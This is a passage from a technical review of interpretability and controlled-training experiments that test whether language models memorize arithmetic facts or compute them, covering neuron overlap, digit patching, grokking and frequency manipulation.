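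*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry for facts. Circuits found on common facts did relatively poorly on rare facts, but circuits found on rare facts did about as well on common facts as the other circuits did. The paper attributes this to how well the model represents each fact, not to a difference in what the circuits can do. An arithmetic study could have the same problem if the model represents rare numbers poorly.

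### Comparing the important neurons

To find out whether a table and a set of heuristics share the same MLPs, a researcher has to compare individual neurons. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 of them in each layer, and Nikankin and colleagues needed only the top 200 per layer to reproduce most of its arithmetic. Suppose a researcher lists the top 200 for common additions and the top 200 for rare ones. If the lists were unrelated, the expected number of neurons on both would be

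$$\frac{k_1k_2}{N}=\frac{200\times 200}{14{,}336}\approx 2.8$$

Almost any measured overlap will be far above this. In Nikankin and colleagues' circuits, about 55 per cent of the important neurons for each operation also matter for another operation, so two lists of important neurons for addition should overlap by more than 55 per cent whether or not frequency matters.

A better baseline is the overlap between two lists from the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index *J*, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. For two circuits of equal size, the share of each that also appears in the other is

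$$\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

In Pythia 1.4B, *J* averaged 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them, which means that two circuits shared about 56 per cent of their connections if they came from the same band and 54 per cent if they came from different bands. They would have shared about 3 per cent by chance. Switching bands therefore changed only slightly more connections than drawing a new sample of words from the same band. A researcher who found only one circuit per band would have seen nearly half the connections change and might have inferred two mechanisms.

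Suppose two 200-neuron lists from common additions share 150 neurons. If a common list and a rare list share 148, the overlap gives no reason to think that the two frequency bands use different neurons. If they share 100, the researcher should switch off the neurons that appear only in the common lists. Accuracy is a poor measure of the damage, because a model that assigns lower probability to its answers on rare problems will make more errors there after the same disruption. Comparing how much the correct answer's score falls in each band is safer.

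Averages can hide stored sums, so a researcher can also rank neurons by their effect on a single common problem, such as 25 + 50. The top neurons are then tested on 25 + 51, which shares an operand, and 24 + 51, which has the same answer. A neuron that matters for 25 + 50 but not for the other two may be part of a stored entry for that sum. If the model looks up only common sums, such neurons should be much harder to find for rare sums.

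### Changing one digit

If a model looks up whole sums, it retrieves each answer in one piece, so it should be impossible to change one digit without changing the others. *Modular Arithmetic* tests this by identifying separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer, then using a second problem to intervene on one of them.

For example, take 512 + 236 = 748 as the base problem and 321 + 143 = 464 as the source. Replacing the units circuit's activations with those from the source problem should change the answer from 748 to 744. Doing the same for the tens circuit should give 768, and for the hundreds circuit, 448. In all the models, for both addition and subtraction, the expected answer became substantially more probable, the original answer became less probable, and the other digits hardly changed. The intervention often changed the model's prediction to the expected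 answer.

This is causal evidence that the models handle the digits of an answer separately. It is strong evidence that they don't look up whole sums in a table, but they could still be looking up the sum of each column.

A researcher could test for an effect of frequency by comparing how often the intervention works on common and rare pairs. If the model uses a general algorithm, the intervention should work about equally often on both. If the model retrieves whole answers for common pairs and calculates the rest, the intervention should fail more often on the common pairs. The new digit must keep the number in the same frequency band. Changing the last digit of 502 to 0, for example, gives 500, which is much more common.

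Patching a digit of an operand is harder to interpret because of carries. Suppose a model is given 512 + 236, and a researcher replaces the part of the activations that represents the last digit of 512 with the corresponding part from a number ending in 9. A model that adds column by column should now treat the problem as 519 + 236 and answer 755 instead of 748.

But the circuits in published studies seem to combine an estimate of the answer's size with its last digit. The patch leaves the estimate near 748 and changes the last digit to 5, so such a model should answer 745, the nearest number ending in 5. A researcher expecting column addition might take 745 as a missed carry and conclude that the model has no general method, even though it correctly applied a different one. The two predictions differ only if the new digit is more than 5 away from the old one, so replacing the 2 with a 4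 gives 750 under both methods.

If the patch gives 745 for both common and rare pairs, the model probably uses the same method for all of them. If it gives 745 for common pairs and unrelated answers for rare ones, the model may represent the rare numbers poorly, or the rules that apply to them may be weaker.

### Removing the weights behind memorized text

Another test for lookup is to remove the parameters that a model uses to recite memorized text and see whether it can still do arithmetic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises as its parameters move away from their trained values.

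When a model has memorized a passage, its error on that passage rises steeply along a few directions, meaning particular combinations of parameter changes. These directions differ between passages, so the error averaged over a large amount of text is almost flat along them. The average stays curved along directions that many passages share. Removing the flat directions should therefore remove memorized passages and preserve what different texts have in common.

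To estimate the average curvature, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each matrix of parameters they computed the covariance of the activations going in and of the gradients coming back, which show how the error responds to the matrix's output. If μⱼ and λᵢ are the eigenvalues of these two covariances, each pair of eigenvectors defines one direction, with a curvature of about λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the most curved directions, a set *S* just large enough that

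$$\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lambda_i\mu_j\;\ge\;0.6\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j$$

They removed the rest from the MLPs in three of the model's 32 layers. For comparison, they also used BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which individual parameters to switch off. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Test | Original model | After removing flat directions | After BalancedSubnet |
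|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

After flat directions were removed, the model's performance was 66 to 74 per cent of its original level on mathematics and 95 to 106 per cent on logical reasoning. In one word problem, it wrote the same steps as before up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave 220 instead of 260. The mathematics tests also included two-digit additions and subtractions, with five solved examples in the prompt.

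Changing the parameters made the model worse at arithmetic, so its arithmetic depends on those directions, but this does not show that the directions store sums. Merullo and colleagues say that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems or that precise calculation may require narrowly used directions. They acknowledge that such directions could contain a sophisticated mechanism like the trigonometric one.

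Their method has trouble separating these possibilities because it averages curvature over general text. Most passages contain no sums, so even a perfect addition algorithm would rarely be used and might look flat. A researcher could instead measure curvature on thousands of addition problems. A general addition algorithm would help with every problem and look curved, while each stored sum would help with only one.

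The comparison with BalancedSubnet also suggests that arithmetic doesn't depend on everything that supports recitation. BalancedSubnet suppressed the training passages almost as well, but accuracy on the word problems fell by only 6.5 points, compared with 22.8 with the other method. However, the model could still recite 60 per cent of the quotations, so BalancedSubnet missed much of what the model had memorized.

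The study did not compare common and rare numbers, but it did roughly compare common and rare facts. Accuracy on companies' chief executives, one of the rarest kinds of fact in the test, fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on the most common kinds hardly changed. The same pattern in arithmetic would fit imprecise representations better than lookup of common sums. If a model looked up common sums and used a shared method for the others, removing the stored sums should reduce accuracy more on the common ones.

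### Whether imprecise numbers cause errors

Poor representations can explain a frequency effect only if low frequency makes a number's representation worse and the worse representation causes errors. An experiment in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* supports the link between representations and errors.

In one study, researchers trained probes to read a number's value from its embedding in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. These models have one token for every number from 0 to 999. Each number has only one embedding, so the researchers trained each probe on some numbers and tested it on others. A probe based on waves was almost always right. So even in the case of rare three-digit numbers, most have precise embeddings in these models.

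In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The researchers adjusted those four embeddings until the probe could read them, without changing the rest of the model. On additions involving these numbers, the error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent, and on multiplications from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent. This is causal evidence that imprecise embeddings produce some arithmetic errors, though about three quarters of the addition errors remained. The researchers call the scale of the experiment anecdotal because there were only four numbers to correct.

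Rarity cannot fully explain these imprecise embeddings, since 0 and 4 are among the most common numbers in text. The researchers did not measure frequency.

They also counted how many of each model's errors involved a number that the probe misread. The share ranged from 41 per cent, for addition in OLMo 2 13B, to none, for subtraction in Llama 3 8B. Interpreting these shares requires knowing how often misread numbers appear in the problems. For Llama 3 1B, that frequency can be calculated if the same four numbers were counted. The additions used operands from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread operand, and it appears in 0.4 per cent of pairs. A misread operand was involved in 4.6 per cent of the errors, more than ten times the share expected by chance. In subtraction, where operands went up to 999, misread numbers appear in 0.6 per cent of problems but only 0.4 per cent of errors. Imprecise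 embeddings may therefore matter for one operation and not for another.

The probe can misread an embedding that is precise. OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, although its embeddings fit the wave pattern poorly. They may encode numbers accurately in some other form.

A researcher could apply the experiment to frequency by correcting the embeddings of rare operands that the probe misreads, then measuring accuracy on new sums that contain them. Random adjustments of the same size would serve as a control. If correcting the embeddings raised accuracy to that of common numbers of similar size, imprecise embeddings would explain the gap. If the embeddings were already precise, or correcting them did not improve accuracy, the researcher would have to look for missing sums, weak rules, or information lost in later layers.

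### Frequency and the number line

The evidence that frequency shapes these representations is weaker. Cacioli's study of Weber's law found that models place numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, where pairs of numbers with the same ratio are equally far apart. On an exact logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are about 65 times as far apart as 927 and 937. A model that relied only on this scale would easily confuse large numbers like these, but the wave patterns in models' activations can still distinguish them.

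Two studies from 2026 relate number frequency to this geometry or to the spread of a number's activations. Awad and colleagues compared the frequency curves of their four training collections with how strongly nine models trained on them compress large numbers. Models trained on collections where number frequencies were more even compressed large numbers less, and models with less compression were better at identifying the larger of two numbers. Awad and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The nine models are not nine independent tests, because they share only four frequency curves. The collections also differ in other ways, such as how much code they contain.

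Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how much a number's activations vary when it appears in different sentences. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, activations varied less for rare numbers than for common ones, and the correlation between a number's frequency and its variation was about 0.84. If the models represented rare numbers less consistently, activations for those numbers should have varied more. Cacioli suggests that activations for common numbers vary more because those numbers appear in more kinds of context.

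This doesn't rule out poor representations of rare numbers. Activations for 937 could be very similar in every sentence and still be too close to those for 927. The study used only five sentences and 26 numbers, all either below 10 or round, such as 15, 90 and 700. The larger numbers in this set are generally rarer, so the correlation could reflect size as well as frequency.

Even a clear number line may have little influence on a model's answers. In the study of Weber's law, Cacioli shifted activations along the line while models compared two quantities. In early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, this changed the answer about four times as much as shifting them in random directions. In later layers, where the pattern was strongest, it changed the answer only 1.2 times as much. This experiment is causal, but it tested comparisons rather than arithmetic, and it did not vary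 how often numbers appeared in training.

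## Tests that control what the model was trained on

The tests described so far use models whose training the researcher didn't control. Razeghi and colleagues found that accuracy correlates with frequency, but matching and regression can correct for other properties only if a researcher thinks to measure them. Comparing saved copies of Pythia doesn't solve this problem, because the counts of all numbers rise during training and 24 remains more common than 23. To show that frequency itself causes a difference in accuracy, the researcher has to control which problems the model sees and how often. If the researcher chooses at random which sums are common, their frequency has no systematic link to their size, roundness or number of carries.

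A researcher can hold back some problems, change how often others appear, or add new sums to an existing model.

### Holding back pairs

Training a small transformer from scratch on a single task is the easiest way to guarantee that test pairs are missing from the training data, which rules out lookup.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 gives 37. Each number from 0 to 112 was one token. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 ordered pairs for 40,000 passes and tested it on the rest. It quickly got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

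By then, the network was adding numbers as turns on five circles, much as the Clock account describes for GPT-J. Its score for each candidate answer *c* was close to

$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}$$

where *k* takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five cosines reach their maximum at the right answer, and at any other answer they fall short by different amounts.

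To see when this method developed, Nanda and colleagues removed the five waves from the network's scores at each stage and measured the effect on the training pairs. Removing them should harm memorized answers only a little but calculated ones a lot.

| Passes | Error on training pairs | Error on held-out pairs | Damage from removing the five waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls quickly | High | Small |
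| 1,400–9,400 | Very low | High | Grows steadily |
| 9,400–14,000 | Very low | Drops suddenly | Levels off |

The network was equally accurate on the training pairs after 1,400 passes and after 14,000, although it had switched from lookup to a general method in between. In the last stage, weight decay removed the memorized answers. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports a similar result for three two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 53, in which a rotation mechanism appeared just as the networks began to generalize.

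The share of possible pairs used for training affects whether and how quickly a network generalizes. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that networks need a minimum amount of data to generalize at all, and that this minimum depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a larger share tends to speed up generalization. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough data, the errors on training and held-out pairs fell at the same time. A network that fails on held-out pairs may therefore just have had too few examples.

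Researchers should also hold back both orders of each test pair. If they choose 30 per cent of ordered pairs at random for training, about 30 per cent of the held-out pairs will appear in the training set in reverse order. Recalling those reversed pairs could explain an accuracy of 30 per cent on the held-out pairs, but not near-perfect accuracy.

### From small networks to language models

This experiment shows that a network can stop looking up answers it has already memorized. A language model that saw "25 + 50" thousands of times may likewise have memorized the answer early in training but calculate it by the end. Frequent exposure alone therefore doesn't show that the finished model looks the answer up.

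Large models may not go through the same stages. The small network trained on each pair in its training set 40,000 times, whereas a language model trains on a few sums very often and on most of them rarely or never. The small networks also never switched from memorizing to generalizing without weight decay or a similar constraint. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use more circuits and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task. Training may also put little pressure on a language model to drop memorized sums, because they take up so little of its capacity.

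### Training on more small numbers

Instead of leaving pairs out, Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, changed how often small numbers appeared. He trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two others, such as 4 for 8 and 12. In one version, he drew both operands evenly from 1 to a million. In the other, he used a log-uniform distribution, in which the frequency of a number *n* is

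$$f(n)\propto\frac{1}{n}$$

This is slightly steeper than the curve that Cacioli fitted to web text. Both operands are below 100 in 11 per cent of the log-uniform examples, but in only about one in 100 million of the evenly drawn ones. In 300 million training examples, that is about 33 million such problems in the log-uniform version and about three in the evenly drawn one. Each pair of numbers below 100 therefore appears more than 3,000 times on average in the log-uniform version.

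Charton tested all the networks on numbers drawn uniformly up to a million and counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 they predicted correctly. The results depended on the number base of the input. For the last column of the table, he also made large divisors more common among the answers.

| Number base | Even operands | Log-uniform operands | Log-uniform operands and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
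| 10 | 13 | 48 | 65 |
| 420 | 38 | 59 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 71 | 91 |
| 2,401 | 14 | 73 | 89 |

Training on more small numbers made the networks better at large ones. Charton suggests that memorizing easy cases helps a network learn hard ones. The networks' errors also followed a rule. The best network trained on log-uniform operands alone answered 1 whenever the correct divisor was 29, and 2 whenever it was 58, because it always chose the largest common divisor among those it had learned. A model trained on small numbers thousands of times more often than large ones can therefore still learn a rule that covers both, so a skewed training set is not by itself evidence of lookup.

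The frequency of answers had a separate effect. When Charton made all the divisors equally common, a base-10 network still sorted pairs into sensible groups, such as those with no common factor of 2 or 5. But the answer it gave for each group changed after every round of training, and its accuracy on random pairs went from 81 to 6 to 4 per cent in successive rounds. With the usual frequencies, it chose the most common answer in the group, which was often right. A language model could similarly use heuristics to narrow a sum to a few candidates, then choose between them by frequency. Its accuracy would then depend on frequency even if it had stored no sums.

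Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, found an even larger benefit on a harder task, finding the remainder when *a* to the power *b* is divided by *c*. Accuracy was 13.2 per cent when *a* and *b* were drawn evenly and 80.4 per cent when they were drawn log-uniformly. Accuracy for the divisors 23, 46, 69 and 92 jumped from 20 to 100 per cent within the same 25 rounds of training, as one would expect if the network had learned something that applies to all multiples of 23. The study used only one random seed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

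Before it mastered the task, this network also responded differently to common and rare inputs. When the right answer was 91, it answered 19 on common inputs and 1 on rare ones. Africa and colleagues suggest that 1 was a fallback for unfamiliar cases. The network may therefore have been learning a general rule while still relying partly on frequency.

### Repeating random examples

Log-uniform sampling makes small numbers more frequent, so it cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of size. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, varied repetition without favouring small numbers. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and changed how many were distinct. The table gives their average results for greatest common divisors after about a billion examples and for multiplication modulo 67 after 600 million.

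| Distinct examples | Divisors correct, out of 100 | Multiplication accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 1.6 |
| 5 million | 38 | 3.8 |
| 25 million | 62 | 40.4 |
| 50 million | 60 | 59.5 |
| 100 million | 37 | 5.4 |
| Unlimited | 27 | 3.0 |

The networks did best with a moderate amount of repetition. They overfitted when there were too few distinct examples and learned little about multiplication within the limit when there were too many.

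Charton and Kempe then drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed set of 50,000 random pairs, so each network saw each of those pairs about 3,000 times. The rest of the examples were new. The networks got 67 divisors right on average, compared with 25 without the repeated set. There are a trillion possible pairs, so recalling 50,000 of them could not have raised the test score noticeably. Repeating some examples must have helped the networks learn a rule that applied to other pairs.

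Choosing small numbers for the repeated set made little difference. Across four settings, networks trained with repeated pairs of numbers below 1,000 averaged 64 correct divisors, the same as networks trained with repeated random pairs. Some of the benefit that Charton found with log-uniform operands may therefore have come from repetition rather than from small numbers being easier.

The best training distribution depends on the task. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) describes networks that predict steps in the Collatz sequence, where the number after n is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. In the usual training data, complicated cases are much rarer than simple ones. Making the complicated cases more common either lowered accuracy or left it unchanged, and networks that read numbers in odd bases learned almost nothing. A skewed distribution is also not always necessary.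 *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) reports that adding a second training task with a larger modulus improved learning without changing how often each input appears.

### Rare patterns among equally common numbers

Even when every operand is equally common in training, some kinds of problem are rarer than others. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers on problems with two, three or four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. Transformers that solved more than 97 per cent of ordinary problems did worse on problems with the largest possible carry in every column, and the drop was greater with more operands.

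Problems with long carries make up about 13 per cent of sums of two numbers, but only about one in 9,400 sums of four. The networks had therefore seen far fewer examples of long carries in sums of four, although no single number was rare. Long carries are also inherently harder, so this result cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of frequency. Training a second network on a set with more long carries could separate them.

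### Teaching a model true and false sums

A researcher can fine-tune an existing language model on additional sums and see which of its other answers change. Suppose a model often gets sums with 937 wrong, and the researcher fine-tunes it on the correct answers to 20 of them. The cause of the errors affects which other answers improve.

| Cause of the original errors | Other problems that should improve |
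|---|---|
| Missing entries in a table of sums | None, except perhaps the same sums with the operands swapped |
| Poor representation of 937 | Other sums and differences that include 937 |
| A weak heuristic | Problems that share the relevant property, such as the same two last digits |
| A faulty step in a general algorithm | All problems that need that step |

Fine-tuning can also teach a model how to respond to the prompt, so a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 20 sums without 937, would serve as a control. *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023) found that training on one-digit problems with misleading text also improved accuracy on two- and three-digit ones, partly because the model became better at recognizing that it should give an answer.

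Training a model on deliberately false sums seems to be a cleaner test. If teaching it that 36 + 48 = 85 also makes it answer 95 to 46 + 48, the training has changed something the model uses for both sums. If only the first answer changes, the model may have stored that sum before the training, but the result doesn't prove it.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) show why that conclusion doesn't follow. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic and made some of the answers in the training data false. A network could memorize the false answers and still answer every new problem correctly. When the researchers removed the neurons responsible for memorization, the network reproduced fewer of the false answers and got more of the true ones right. Networks trained with weight decay or dropout, which disables random neurons during training, didn't memorize the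 false answers at all.

A network with a general method for addition can store a false sum as an exception. If training a model on a false sum changes only its answer to that sum, the model may still have been calculating the true answer before. The change could also fail to spread because of the method used to make it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that methods for editing ordinary facts fail to change related facts consistently. A change that spreads to other sums is more informative, since it is hard to explain by a table with a separate entry for each sum.

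Researchers can also use false sums to check the tests that examine a model's neurons. They could train a model on a few hundred false sums and see whether ranking neurons by their effect on a single problem finds the stored answers. If it does, but finds nothing similar for 25 + 50, that is better evidence against lookup than the null result for 25 + 50 alone.

These networks learned from scratch, so their results may not apply to fine-tuning a language model. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) provides a full design for pretrained models but reports no outcomes. The design uses the 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. The researcher first fine-tunes a model on the correct sums, then on a random wrong answer for each. Next, the researcher retrains the model on the correct answers to 57 of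 the sums and checks whether it also returns to the correct answers for the other 24. Other copies learn a rule, such as adding 18 to every sum, while a control copy learns random offsets.

The design has some weaknesses as a test for lookup. Fine-tuning may suppress the original answers without erasing them, so a whole table could recover at once. A model could also follow the rule by looking up a sum and then adding 18. And because the design treats 5 + 3 and 3 + 5 as separate problems, on average about 15 of the 24 held-out sums will appear in reverse order among the 57 training sums. Using three-digit sums and keeping both orders of a sum in the same set would make the test more informative.

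### What each design costs

Most of these experiments need only one graphics processor (GPU), but controlling how often facts appear throughout pretraining costs far more. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) removed passages that already contained the facts under study, then inserted those facts a set number of times. Training all its models took more than 2,000 hours on 128 GPUs, which comes to about half a million dollars at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

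| Design | Hardware in published work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs in a small network | Public online notebook | Little direct evidence about language models |
| Changed frequencies in a small network | One V100 GPU | Some settings need 25 or more runs |
| Fine-tuning on true or false sums | One T4 GPU for models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, one A100 for up to 1.5 billion | Adds to training that has already taken place |
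| Controlled frequencies in pretraining | 128 A100 GPUs for more than 2,000 hours | Cost |

A group without a pretraining budget could also resume training from a saved copy of Pythia or OLMo and insert sums into ordinary text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) offers a template, with book excerpts instead of sums. It divides the excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810, balanced for predictability, and shows them to the model between 1 and 128 times.

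A researcher could randomly assign 4,000 three-digit sums to eight equal groups, with each sum appearing in the training data once in the first group, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on up to 128 times. At eight tokens per sum, this adds only about a million tokens. Further training of a one-billion-parameter model on two billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. This would take about 27 hours on an A100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed.

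Researchers can use the same run to separate the effect of pair frequency from that of operand frequency by testing the model on the inserted sums, on new sums with the same operands, and on sums with matched operands that received no extra training. If accuracy rises with repetition only on the inserted sums, the model has probably stored them. If it rises equally on new sums with the same operands, repetition has improved how the model handles those numbers. The experiment would not detect any effect of frequent small numbers early in pretraining, when they may help most in learning a general method.
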